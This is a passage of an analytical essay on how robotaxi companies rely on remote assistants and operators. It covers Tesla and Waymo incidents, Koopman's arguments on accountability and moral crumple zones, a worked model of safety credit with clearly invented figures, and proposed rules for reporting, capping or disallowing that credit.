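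Software strict enough to refuse most bad suggestions from remote agents will probably refuse some good ones too, and each refusal can leave a car in the road for longer. Smith speculated that during the power cut, agents could still reach the cars but the cars rejected all their suggestions. Waymo later pointed to the backlog instead.

### Tesla's operators at the controls

The promise to reject bad advice doesn't cover a person who is driving the car. Three of Tesla's crashes show what can happen when the software hands over control. They appear in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), which draws on Tesla's own crash reports:

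| Date | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | the software would not move forward | a metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | the safety monitor asked for help with navigation | a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | the car had stopped on a dead-end road | a hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

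Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was in the car for both Austin crashes, with no passengers. The monitor and the remote operator were therefore both in a position to notice the fence, but the car still hit it.

These crashes do little to weaken the claim that a car can wait safely. In the July narrative, as EVwire reproduces it, the car was stopped at the right-hand side of the street before the operator turned it across the road and up the kerb. The software had left the car in a tolerable place, and the operator made things worse. The crashes are better evidence against assuming that remote help can only improve safety. Steakley said remote control takes place within a "carefully validated safety envelope", with limits on speed and acceleration. Those limits probably kept the damage small, but they didn't prevent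 the collisions.

Two of the crashes had already happened when Steakley wrote to Markey on March 26, 2026. Steakley did not answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part. The public learned what had happened only in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash narratives.

Electrek also observed that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. This does not show how often remote driving goes wrong, because crash reports cover only collisions.

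### What the record owes to remote help

Incident reports are poor evidence of whether the service's safety record depends on human help, because nobody files a report when a remote agent gives the right answer and the car stays behind a school bus.

If a remote agent's "No" can send a car past a school bus, as in Austin, a "Yes" can presumably keep one stopped, at least in cases where the software would otherwise have gone. Whether such cases exist depends on what the car does while it waits for an answer. By McNamara's account, the software usually resolves its question before the agent replies, so the alternative to human help is often the software's own judgment, and a car that can wait safely may not do so.

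The claim that remote help contributed nothing to the safety record therefore looks doubtful for traffic violations. It is more plausible for serious crashes, which usually develop too quickly for a remote agent to intervene. In San Francisco, for example, the car braked for the moped without waiting for remote advice.

Agents can also affect what happens after a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in the traffic lane. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. The agent did nothing to prevent the collision, but in a worse crash a quick emergency call could affect how badly someone is hurt, and moving the car could prevent a second collision. A responsible human driver would do both, so it is fair to include these actions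 when comparing Waymo's service with human driving, though less fair to credit them to the software.

### When a driver becomes an assistant

The companies' reply also depends on the remote person not being a driver. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman argues against this premise with a thought experiment about a trolley that follows a fixed route on public roads, where the only decisions are when to stop and go. In each version, the operator wrongly sends the vehicle through a red light and it hits someone.

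| Scenario | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1a | A person on board works an accelerator and a brake. |
| 1b | Ride-hail cars with automatic steering replace the trolleys. Drivers still work the pedals. |
| 2 | The driver moves to a remote centre with a video feed and realistic controls. |
| 3 | "Stop" and "go" buttons replace the pedals. |
| 4 | Software decides when to stop and go. The person watches and corrects its mistakes. |
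| 5 | When the software is unsure about a light, it stops and asks whether the light is green or red. |
| 6a | The person no longer watches all the time, and connects only when the software asks. |
| 6b | Investigators discover that the buttons feed a machine-learning system, which has learned to move the vehicle when the person presses "go". |
| 7 | The company renames the person a "remote assistant". It changes nothing technical. |

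Almost everyone would call the person in 1a a driver and hold them responsible for running the light. Koopman sees no later point at which that responsibility obviously disappears. Yet in scenario 7 the company says no human was driving, because the software makes all the decisions and the assistant only advises it.

Arguments of this form can mislead because small changes can add up to a large one. The person in 6a has a much smaller job than the person in 4, since they aren't responsible when the software misses a red light and doesn't ask them about it. Koopman accepts this and treats that case as a failure of the automation. His argument covers only the moments when someone answers a question, and its step from 6b to 7, where only the job title changes, is hard to fault.

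Scenario 6b is easier to dispute because Koopman stipulates that pressing "go" is essentially guaranteed to move the vehicle. If the software refused half of all wrong "go" commands, the operator would have less control and "assistant" would be a more accurate title. The right title therefore depends partly on how often the car rejects bad advice, which engineers can measure. In the two known Waymo cases, the car did what the agent's answer implied.

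### How nobody and somebody can both take the blame

Koopman's larger objection is that the new title leaves nobody accountable. If a human driver carelessly runs a red light, the victim can sue for negligence, and the driver's employer may have to pay. If a product is at fault, the victim must bring a product liability case, which Koopman says is more expensive and harder to win. A company therefore benefits if it can say that no person made a mistake, and it can say this by calling the agent an adviser to the software. The software can't be held accountable because it isn't a legal person.

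Koopman, who says he is not a lawyer, probably overstates how complete this protection is. A company's job titles don't bind a court, and a victim could argue that the company itself was negligent in training or supervising its agents. But the case would be harder if the agent worked for a contractor abroad. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, and Waymo uses vendors to oversee its agents abroad.

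This is nearly the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because a person has real influence over a dangerous event but neither they nor anyone else has recognised responsibility for it. Koopman worries about both outcomes, and writes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that blaming every crash on "semi-disposable remote assistants" is unlikely to make roads safer.

A single design can produce both results because people ask about blame for different purposes. In court, a company could argue that the software was driving and its agent was only an adviser. A journalist or manager looking at the same event sees that the agent answered a clear question wrongly, and calls it human error. Waymo's crash report on the San Francisco red-light case, for example, lists the driver or operator as "None" and leaves out the agent. School Bus Fleet's headline about Waymo's Austin case mentions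 human error but not the design.

The agent can also face consequences at work that have no equivalent for the designers. McNamara wrote that Waymo imposes "instant decertification for mistakes" and requires retraining before an agent can handle live requests again. That is a sensible precaution, and much milder than a criminal charge. Aurora says it also considers whether an error calls for changes to its tools or procedures, which is a better way to find out why somebody gave a wrong answer. Waymo has not said what happened to the agent in the school bus case, but under its policy an agent could lose certification for an answer that the company says its car was free to reject.

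## The reply that bounded credit is legitimate

A developer can also admit that remote staff affect safety and try to count their contribution honestly. Bounded credit is safety credit that covers only named hazards and only as much human effectiveness as the evidence supports. For example, a developer might claim that its staff prevent 60% of the crashes in which another vehicle hits a stranded robotaxi, and claim no credit for them on any other hazard.

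The argument for bounded credit is that safety depends on the whole operation. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. If the assistants prevent crashes, a safety case that ignores them gets the risk wrong, as does one that exaggerates their skill. Ignoring them also leaves out g, the dangerous events they cause. A company that takes no credit for its assistants has less reason to study their wrong answers, because its safety case doesn't rely on the assistants.

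European law also treats the person as part of the operation. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) explain that European Union rules require remote assistants to be ready at all times to support highly automated vehicles that approach the limits of their operating conditions. A safety case that left out the assistant would describe an operation that those rules don't allow.

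### Why asking for help can be a good sign

Koopman is one of the companies' harshest critics on accountability, but agrees with them that needing help does not make the technology a failure. Any useful robot will meet situations its training didn't cover. Koopman calls getting help safely "a feature", provided the robot requests help when it should, stays safe while it waits and doesn't cause harm by following bad advice.

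Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, defends Waymo's remote staff on similar grounds. Taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and truckers call their fleet managers about bad weather, and nobody concludes that human drivers are inadequate. A car that can't determine which lane traffic cones have closed should request human help, because otherwise it will either freeze or proceed with unwarranted confidence. Miller adds that waiting for software that can handle everything would mean waiting forever, while about 40,000 people a year die on American roads.

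The deaths are a reason to deploy automated cars only if the cars would prevent many of them. Either way, the deaths are irrelevant to how the staff's contribution should be counted. The comparison with dispatchers is better, though Koopman (2026) points out in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* that a person who asks for advice, unlike a machine, is accountable for what they do with it.

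Miller's defence is also hard to reconcile with the companies' claim to take no safety credit. If a car would sometimes make a dangerous decision without help, then its human helpers prevent some of those decisions. Koopman similarly argues that asking for a decision is a waste of time if a different answer would not have changed what the car did. Miller does, however, criticise the industry's reluctance to discuss how it uses remote staff.

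### Conditions for taking credit

Koopman's 2026 talk lists what has to happen for remote help to work. The software must recognise an unfamiliar situation and reduce the risk, then call for help over a reliable connection. A skilled person must be available, work out what is going on and have the authority to act. Someone writing a safety case would also need to measure the results. That suggests six conditions for credit:

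1. The safety case names the hazard that the person is supposed to control.
2. Something reliably alerts the person to it.
3. The person has enough time to act.
4. The person has enough information to judge the situation and enough authority to change the outcome.
5. The developer has measured how often people succeed at this task.
6. The developer counts the errors people make and subtracts the harm.

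The alert, the time and the quality of the judgment correspond roughly to q, t and c in the earlier model, and a failure of any one can cancel the credit. In 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a Waymo competitor, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and trapped her underneath. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the car sent a crash alert to its remote centre but began pulling over before anyone replied, and dragged her. Because the car did not wait for a reply, even a highly skilled remote agent would have earned no credit.

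Measurement has to continue after the service launches. UL 4600 provides for this with safety performance indicators, which Koopman (2021) says monitor whether the claims in a safety case are still valid. If a safety case relies on 95% of answers arriving in time, an indicator would track how many arrive late. Researchers are still working out what to track. Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, use hazard analysis to derive such measures for the safety drivers and remote operators of heavy vehicles.

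### A blocked road and a pedestrian

Suppose a robotaxi stops at a fallen tree across a quiet street and alerts a remote agent for help getting round it. The alert can be very reliable, because a simple timer can detect that the car hasn't moved, even if the software can't identify the tree. The agent has minutes to respond, can see the tree on camera and can suggest a route or send a crew. The company can record how long each rescue took and whether the car hit anything on the way out.

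This meets most of the conditions easily, but the developer still has to name a hazard. If the car is safe where it stopped, the agent removes little danger, and the main benefit is that the passenger gets home. Possible hazards include another driver hitting the stopped car, or the car blocking an ambulance. *When Stopping Fails* also suggests that remote help could reduce the time first responders spend moving stranded vehicles. The credit is larger where stopping is more dangerous, such as just beyond a bend, but the agent also has less time to help there.

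Suppose a pedestrian steps out 75 feet in front of a robotaxi travelling at 35 mph. The car will reach them in about 1.5 seconds. If the software detects the pedestrian, it should brake without requesting help, and if it doesn't, it has no reason to send a request. Even if it did send one, the network delay would leave only about 1.2 seconds for someone to look at the video, understand it and respond.

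That isn't enough for a driver in the car, let alone a remote assistant. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average reaction time of about 2.7 seconds for drivers asked to take over. In its own road tests, two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane. Koopman thinks ten seconds may be enough on an empty highway, but that a driver may need 45 seconds or a minute to make sense of a chaotic scene. The safety credit for a remote assistant in the pedestrian case should therefore be zero.

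The Austin school bus incident falls somewhere between these cases. The hazard was specific, the car was stationary, and it sent the right question to a remote agent. A developer could in principle take credit for agents' answers to that question, but only at a success rate that accounts for errors like the one the agent in Michigan made.

A developer can't claim credit for a person who had too little time, information or authority to prevent an event, and nobody can fairly blame that person for it. Koopman says that if the law held remote assistants responsible for negligent advice, they would at least need a driving licence, performance monitoring, adequate information and adequate control over the vehicle. He advises against that approach because it could turn them into moral crumple zones, and would rather hold the manufacturer responsible. Whether or not the law holds remote assistants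 responsible, a written list of hazards would give them some protection, because a company could hardly blame them for failing to avoid a pedestrian if its safety case assigned them no role in avoiding pedestrians.

### How better software can make supervision worse

Koopman and Osyk's safety case for road testing is an example of how to limit the credit given to continuous human supervision. Two of its three conditions concern the test driver's alertness and skill. The third requires the software to fail in ways a human can supervise, because even an excellent driver can do little if the software fails without warning at the worst moment.

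Let m be the share of failures that the driver misses or mishandles, which is 1 − p in the earlier notation. The rate of failures that get past both the software and the driver is

U = f × m(f)

The notation m(f) means the driver's miss rate depends on how often the software fails. If better software halves f and the driver stays equally attentive, U halves too. If m doubles in response, U stays the same, and if m more than doubles, the test car becomes more dangerous despite its better software.

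People tend to miss more when there is less to catch, as the NTSB wrote after the Tempe crash. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles: Hazard Detection Failures Are a Matter of Time* (2018) compares watching an automated car with classic vigilance tasks, in which people must stay attentive for long periods to catch rare and unpredictable events.

The following invented numbers show what can happen as the software improves:

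| How often the software fails | Dangerous failures per million miles (f) | Share the driver misses (m) | Uncaught failures per million miles (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly often | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Infrequently | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Very infrequently | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Almost never | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The software in the second row is ten times better than in the first, but the operation is five times more dangerous. Koopman and Osyk call this region the "valley of degraded supervision". Beyond it, the software is so reliable that even a fairly inattentive driver is enough, especially if the car can detect its own failures and give plenty of warning.

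Their curves are also hypothetical, so they show that the valley is possible but not where it lies for any particular car. The practical advice is still sound, because developers are likely to relax supervision as the software improves, when they may need to make it stricter.

### Whether the same problem affects on-call staff

Remote agents who only answer requests don't have to watch for failures, so boredom can't make them miss one in the same way. The equivalent of Koopman and Osyk's third condition is that the software should be able to detect its own failures.

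Improving the software could make that less true. Suppose that in eight of every ten dangerous failures the software detects the problem and requests help, and in the other two it doesn't detect the problem. Engineers will probably find the eight easier to fix, because each one left a request in the log. If they fix four of the eight and neither of the other two, f falls from 10 to 6 per million miles, and q falls from 0.80 to 0.67. With the same staff, the whole-operation rate falls from 2.88 to about 2.5. The agents catch a smaller share of failures, but the operation still gets safer, unlike in the valley. It would become more dangerous only if the agents also got worse.

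On-call staff may still have trouble, because they have to be alert enough to respond quickly and the requests that remain after the easy ones disappear may be harder. Real danger can also be rare even when requests are common. If 99 out of 100 questions about school buses are false alarms, an agent could answer "No" every time and be right 99% of the time, yet never stop a car from passing a loading bus. A developer who wants credit for c therefore has to measure it on dangerous cases, because accuracy across all requests could hide complete failure on those cases.

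Some remote staff do monitor vehicles continuously, often several at once. Koopman and Osyk's argument applies to these staff almost unchanged, and those watching several vehicles may also be looking at the wrong screen when something happens.

### The ceiling set by requests for help

In the earlier formula, t and c can't be greater than 1, so even perfect on-call staff can't catch a larger share of failures than q, the share in which the software asks for help. The lowest possible whole-operation rate is

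f(1 − q) + g

In the invented fleet, where q is 0.80, that is 10 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 2.1 dangerous events per million miles. The 0.1 remains because agents can still cause harm in other sessions, such as those where the car sends an unnecessary question.

| Share of dangerous failures in which the software asks (q) | Lowest possible rate per million miles |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 |
| 80% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 0.6 |
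| 99% | 0.2 |

Perfect staff would therefore lower this fleet's rate only from 2.88 to 2.1. Raising q from 0.80 to 0.95 with the existing staff would lower it further, to about 1.5. But software that asks for help more often also creates more work for the staff. If the extra requests reduced the share answered in time from 95% to below 80%, the operation would be more dangerous than before. Koopman warns that cautious software needs a larger reserve of staff for events such as power cuts.

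Silent failures do happen. Koopman mentions that robotaxis from two companies drove into freshly poured concrete because the construction markings differed too much from their training data. He thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car doesn't detect that it should ask for help.

### How well remote operators perform

The most detailed road data come from Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely with a steering wheel and pedals. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 of its remote drivers during training in Las Vegas. They drove 14,292 km with a safety driver in the car, who took control 183 times because of the remote driver's mistakes, or about once every 78 km.

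Most of the improvement came early. The distances between interventions below follow from the paper's figures for its two groups, drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience and those with 200 to 800 km:

| Reason the safety driver took over | Under 200 km of experience | 200 to 800 km |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driver was impatient or too slow to react around other road users or obstacles | every 84 km | every 508 km |
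| Remote driver reacted to a sign or light, but braked too late at over 6 mph | every 165 km | every 1,270 km |
| Remote driver left the lane while turning at under 12 mph | every 197 km | every 5,080 km |

The last figure rests on only two interventions. In most of the late-braking cases among beginners, the driver had seen the sign or traffic light and called it out, so the difficulty was in controlling the car rather than noticing the hazard. Mistakes were also common at low speeds, with about 61% of the interventions for impatience occurring below 6 mph, often at junctions. A low speed limit for remote driving may therefore reduce the damage from errors more than the number of errors.

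The study doesn't establish how many of the 183 mistakes would have caused a crash. It also excludes technical failures and other people's bad driving, and covers only dry daylight conditions on roads with limits up to 35 mph. Only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 500 km, so if the weaker drivers left early, the improvement would look larger than it was. Hans works for Vay. A companion paper on the same interventions, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), also found less harsh braking and steering with experience, and identified communication delay and the limited physical feel of the car as remaining problems.

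These people drove continuously, so their error rates can't be used for agents who answer questions. Laboratory studies are closer to that job. Schrank and colleagues tested 37 people as remote assistants at a simulated busy junction, sometimes in fog. The camera angle affected how long they took to decide, and drawing boxes around other road users helped compensate for the fog. In an earlier experiment by the same group, such boxes also reduced collisions when assistants had to tell a car when it could turn left. An agent's accuracy therefore depends partly on the display, and a developer who changes the display may need to measure accuracy again.

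Workload also affects how well human fallback works. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 participants up to four simultaneous requests from cars at road works. The participants could handle several requests at once, but performed worse when they did.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* notes that earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, partly because researchers mixed watching with intervening. The Coventry University study tested continuous monitoring alone, with experienced drivers watching simulated cars. Highways News, in an article of the same title, reports that the drivers did best with about five cars and much worse with nine. They took 13 seconds on average to respond, in which time a car at 35 mph travels about 670 feet. They only had to decide whether a standby driver should step in,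 and that driver would need more time to respond.

Some participants watching only three cars intervened too often. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) similarly found that a remote operator was more likely to intervene when there was no visual alert, although the researchers had expected more missed interventions. Unnecessary interventions are easy to overlook in a study of catch rates, but some will cause harm, and g should include that harm.

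Evidence from other robots is thinner and mixed. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), beginners operating a laboratory robot remotely succeeded less than half the time in their first two runs, but every time by the sixth. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators steered a guidewire to its target in 53 of 54 attempts, and a robot malfunction caused the only failure. With so few attempts, the true rate of operator error could still be as high as about 5%. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a mobile robot became significantly slower and less accurate as the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. A network that takes 150 milliseconds each way has a total delay of 300 milliseconds, the top of that range.

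This evidence suggests that training, display design and workload greatly affect the catch rate, so a developer can't rely on a rate measured in someone else's operation. It doesn't establish the rate for a working robotaxi service.

### Who controls the data

Critics can reply that a bound is only as reliable as the data behind it, and the developer controls nearly all of the data. The developer decides which failures count as dangerous and which answers count as correct, and can choose when to test its staff. The seven companies that Senator Markey questioned wouldn't disclose how often their staff intervene. A company could meet all six conditions on paper and still claim far too much credit for human fallback.

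The objection is serious, but it applies to the software as well. A developer that takes no credit for humans still estimates f from its own logs and simulations, so disallowing human credit doesn't make the remaining claim independent. Human performance may need more frequent checks, though, because a company can replace its contractor or cut a shift without changing the software.

The best answer is to let outsiders check claims about human fallback and to give no credit for anything they can't check. Koopman (2023) urged San Francisco's transportation authority to require companies to report crashes, injuries, traffic violations and disruption to emergency services during both testing and commercial service, with the power to audit those reports. He has also called for auditable logs of who took part in each remote session.

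Crash and violation reports can expose a large exaggeration. If a developer claimed 0.6 dangerous events per million miles and the true rate was 2.88, ten million miles would produce about 29 events instead of six, far too many to attribute to chance. But this evidence would arrive after the harm, and it wouldn't show how much of the safety came from people.

An auditor could test the staff separately by adding recorded scenes with known answers to their normal queue. About 300 correct answers in a row would support a claim of 99% accuracy on that kind of question, with 95% confidence. Checking q is harder because the auditor would have to search ordinary driving records for dangerous mistakes that the software never noticed, and these are rare in a good fleet. If the auditor can't rule out a q of 0.5, the invented developer should accept a floor of 5.1 events per million miles, not 2.1,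 however well its staff perform in the tests.

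## Proposals to separate, cap or disallow the credit

Auditing each developer's claim takes skilled staff and depends on data that the companies control. A regulator could instead apply one rule to everyone. It could make developers publish the software's rate alongside the rate for the whole operation, cap the credit they take for human help, or disallow that credit. It could also leave the figures as they are and hold the manufacturer liable for any harm, whoever made the mistake, as Koopman has argued. Nobody seems to have set out the other three rules in full for robots, so the versions below draw on Senator Markey's demands for disclosure, practice in the chemical industry and research on remote driving.

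The invented fleet gives a way to compare the proposals. Its software alone would produce 10 dangerous events per million miles, and the whole operation produces 2.88. Suppose a regulator lets a fleet operate only if its rate is 4 or lower.

### Publishing both rates

Under separate reporting, the developer publishes 10 and 2.88 side by side. This corrects the mislabelled figure without anyone having to decide how much credit the staff deserve.

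Engineers would have to estimate the automation-alone rate. For remote assistants, they could replay the logged sessions in a simulator:

1. Restore the scene as it was just before the agent's answer reached the car.
2. Delete the answer and let the software do whatever it does when nobody replies.
3. Simulate how other road users respond, because they can't simply repeat their recorded movements once the car behaves differently.
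4. Run the scene many times with small variations, and note the share of runs that end in a dangerous event.
5. Add up those shares for all the sessions that really ended safely, and divide by the miles driven.

The result is *a*, the rate of dangerous events that people prevented. The engineers also replay the sessions that ended badly, with the answer deleted. If the event disappears, the agent caused it, and the rate of such events is *g*. The automation-alone rate is f = H − g + a.

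The answer depends heavily on the model. Suppose that agents changed the car's plan in 100 safely completed sessions per million miles. The shares in this table are also invented:

| What the simulator assumes | Share of sessions that turn dangerous | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|
| The car acts on its own best guess, and nobody gets out of its way | 7.22% | 10 |
| The car acts on its own best guess, and other people avoid half of the dangerous events | 3.61% | 6.39 |
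| The car stays where it is, and another vehicle occasionally hits it | 1% | 3.78 |

Only the last estimate is below the limit of 4. A developer allowed to choose the assumptions could therefore cut its published rate by more than half without changing the software.

An auditor can fairly easily check the assumption about waiting by cutting the connection on a test track and watching what the car does. The reactions of other road users are harder to check. If all companies used the same standard model, their figures would at least be comparable, even if the model was somewhat wrong.

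Simulation results also depend on how the sensors are modeled. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, which probably overstated how well its braking system would have performed. A replay that gives the software a clean list of objects would leave out the perception problem that triggered the request for help. Using the original sensor recordings avoids this, but they were made from the car's actual path, so they become less useful as the simulated car moves away from it.

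An honest developer would probably publish a range for f. A range is less satisfying than a single number, and critics and companies could argue at length over a wide one. Separate reporting also leaves the regulator with the hardest decision, which is whether the limit of 4 applies to the software or to the whole operation.

### Capping the credit

A cap would limit the share of failures that a safety case can assume people will catch, even if the developer's own data support a higher share. With a hypothetical cap of half, the fleet's rate would be 10 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 5.1, and the fleet would fail.

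That equals the floor when staff are perfect and *q* is 0.5, so a cap of half is a crude allowance for a *q* that nobody can verify. The cap also limits how far an optimistic assumption can lower the reported rate. The developer who assumed a catch rate of 95% and claimed 0.6 events per million miles would have to report 5.1 as well.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses a limit of this kind for chemical plants and similar sites. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that relies on a person to act can ordinarily be credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10, which assumes that it fails at least one time in ten. A company can claim more, but only if it treats the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which must meet a more demanding standard. In separate guidance on control systems, HSE usually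 assumes a 0.1 probability that an operator will fail to act correctly in a well-designed system. It accepts that 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, but nothing lower.

This numerical limit would have little effect on robotaxi claims. The people in the invented fleet catch 72.2% of failures, which reduces risk by a factor of only 3.6, so an honest claim would already fall within the limit. The developer who dishonestly claimed 95% would have to claim 90% instead, but could still report 1.1 events per million miles when the true rate is 2.88.

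Chemical plants also have more reliable alarms. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* gives example calculations in which ordinary control hardware contributes 0.045 to the chance of failure, a little under half of the 0.1 allowance. The hypothetical robotaxi's software fails to raise the alarm in 20% of dangerous failures, which is twice the whole allowance even before counting human error.

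The conditions attached to the number are much stricter than the number itself. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes how HSE's specialists review layer of protection analysis, a method that adds up the risk reduction from independent safeguards. HSE would not accept a claim of credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or who has other demands on their time. Both usually apply to a remote assistant, because the car's software decides whether to call, the assistant sees through the car's cameras, and the same assistant serves other cars. A strict reading of the chemical industry's rules would therefore give that assistant no credit.

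That seems too harsh, because a person can often recognise something in a camera image that the software misread, so their judgment is partly independent even though both rely on the same image. The two jobs also differ in frequency. HSE expresses reliability as a chance of failure per demand for safety functions needed no more than about once a year, while a remote agent answers questions all day. Practice might make the agent better at this than a plant operator, or routine might make them careless. The precedent is a decent argument for making developers justify large claims about people, but it doesn't justify a cap of one-half, nine-tenths or any other value for robots.

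A cap also removes the reward for having good staff. Under a cap of half, the hypothetical company could let the share of requests answered in time fall from 95% to 66%, and its official figure would stay at 5.1 while the true rate rose from 2.88 to about 5.1.

### Allowing no credit

Under a no-credit rule, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. The regulator ignores the harm that staff prevent but still counts the harm they cause, so the hypothetical fleet's rate becomes 10 + 0.1 = 10.1.

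Most of the robotaxi companies have already accepted half of this rule by disclaiming credit. Brettin and colleagues make the closest engineering proposal, which would allow remote operation only in conditions where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system built solely for that purpose. In their construction-site example, a remote operator could guide the car into the site only if the car could stop safely after losing its connection.

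The proposal is attractive because the safety argument then depends on a stopping system that engineers can design and test, rather than on a mobile network. It is narrower than a no-credit rule because it covers only connection failures, and the operator's contribution can still be counted when the connection works.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Brettin and colleagues point out that stopping without analysing the surroundings isn't really a minimal risk manoeuvre, and that even a proper one can leave too much risk. *When Stopping Fails* lists examples. During bad weather in Austin in 2024, several automated cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In 2025, a food-delivery robot held up a fire engine.

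*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, describes another case. In August 2025, an automated vehicle became stranded near an active grass fire outside Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about half an hour to get into it and move it.

People noticed these cases because something went wrong, so they don't show how often stopping is dangerous. They do show that a rule could approve a vehicle for stopping in a dangerous place. A sensible no-credit rule would have to judge where the vehicle stops and for how long. A person who can move the vehicle is often the best remedy for a bad stop, but a no-credit rule gives developers the least reason to employ one.

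### Which rules would let the fleet operate

The last column of this table gives the worst software that each rule would accept if the staff performed as they do now:

| Rule | Figure compared with the limit of 4 | Can the fleet operate? | Highest f that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates published, limit applied to the whole operation | 2.88 | Yes | 14.0 |
| Both rates published, limit applied to the software | 10 | No | 4.0 |
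| Credit capped at half | 5.1 | No | 7.8 |
| No credit, human-caused events counted | 10.1 | No | 3.9 |

The same cars and staff pass or fail depending on the rule, although the public faces 2.88 dangerous events per million miles in every case. If the limit of 4 is the most risk the public should have to accept, the cap and the no-credit rule would ban a fleet that meets it.

A regulator might still prefer them because the staff could become unavailable. Suppose nobody answers during an outage and the rate returns to 10. Outages would have to affect about 16% of the fleet's miles before its average rate exceeded 4. If only the average matters, occasional outages are therefore a weak reason to ignore the staff.

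Overloads of remote staff are a better reason to limit the credit if they coincide with emergencies. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 overloaded Waymo's staff and also disabled traffic lights, which probably made driving harder for the software. Senator Cortese's office says that emergency responders trying to reach automated-vehicle companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. An average over millions of miles can hide a few hours like that. A separate test of how the fleet behaves with no remote staff would address this directly, and the staff could still be credited for what they contribute on other days.

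### Making the manufacturer answer for the harm

Koopman would change who is responsible, not how safety is calculated. Under his preferred rule, the manufacturer of the "computer driver" is accountable for any negligent driving while the computer is engaged, even if the computer was following bad advice from a remote assistant. If the computer can't handle a situation, it should hand over full responsibility to a qualified human driver and keep the car safe during the handover. Either the computer or a person is then fully in charge at every moment. If neither the computer nor a remote driver can handle the driving, the car needs a safety driver on board.

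Koopman thinks remote assistants' decisions can cause harm. He asks readers to imagine that the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had first waited for instructions, and that a remote operator had told it to pull over and then ignored signs that someone was underneath. Most people would assign that operator some blame.

Koopman still opposes making assistants the main target of liability, partly because it could turn them into moral crumple zones. Assistants also often have a poor view of the scene, little time to understand it and a delayed connection. The law may be unable to reach them. If an assistant in Central America wrongly sent a car through a red light in Oklahoma, where state law treats the software as responsible for traffic violations, Koopman thinks nobody would be responsible for a resulting death. He expects competition to push companies towards the cheapest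 assistants that the rules allow, and eventually towards chatbots.

Koopman's recommendations for state law differ slightly from the simple version of the rule. The manufacturer would be primarily responsible unless a remote driver was fully controlling the vehicle with a conventional steering wheel and pedals. Remote staff would need a licence for that type of vehicle, documented training and periodic tests, and would have to work in a specified jurisdiction, such as the same state. They could still be held legally responsible for negligent or reckless behaviour. The exception for remote drivers could encourage a company to install steering wheels in its remote centre so that it can shift blame to the staff who use them. Koopman partly addresses this problem by insisting that companies also be held responsible for unsafe remote operators, regardless of their arrangements with contractors.

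The best argument for Koopman's rule is that it works even if nobody knows f or q. In the invented fleet, late and wrong answers account for 0.78 of the 2.88 dangerous events per million miles, and agents cause another 0.1. If courts blamed the agents for those events, the company would be liable for only 2 per million miles, and training its staff better would not reduce its liability. Under Koopman's rule the company is liable for all 2.88, so it has a reason to fix whichever part is cheapest.

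But liability mostly applies after someone has been hurt. The Austin school bus case had no victim, so there was nobody to bring a lawsuit. A company can also settle privately, as Uber did with Elaine Herzberg's family, without the public learning how often people rescue its software. The rule also doesn't prevent misleading safety claims, because a manufacturer that pays for every crash can still present 2.88 as the software's own record.

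### What lawmakers have done

American lawmakers have mostly focused on staffing, disclosure and emergency response. On March 31, 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, to investigate the companies' remote assistance operations. In the letter, he accepted that remote operators may be "an important redundancy mechanism", a less hostile view of human help than his public criticism might suggest.

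The same day, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for remote operators' locations, qualifications and communication delays, along with "robust reporting requirements". He does not appear to have introduced it by early December. Of these provisions, the reporting requirements would matter most for safety credit. The average one-way delays his office collected from companies ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Delays in that range could matter a great deal for remote driving, but not much for a remote assistant who takes several seconds to answer.

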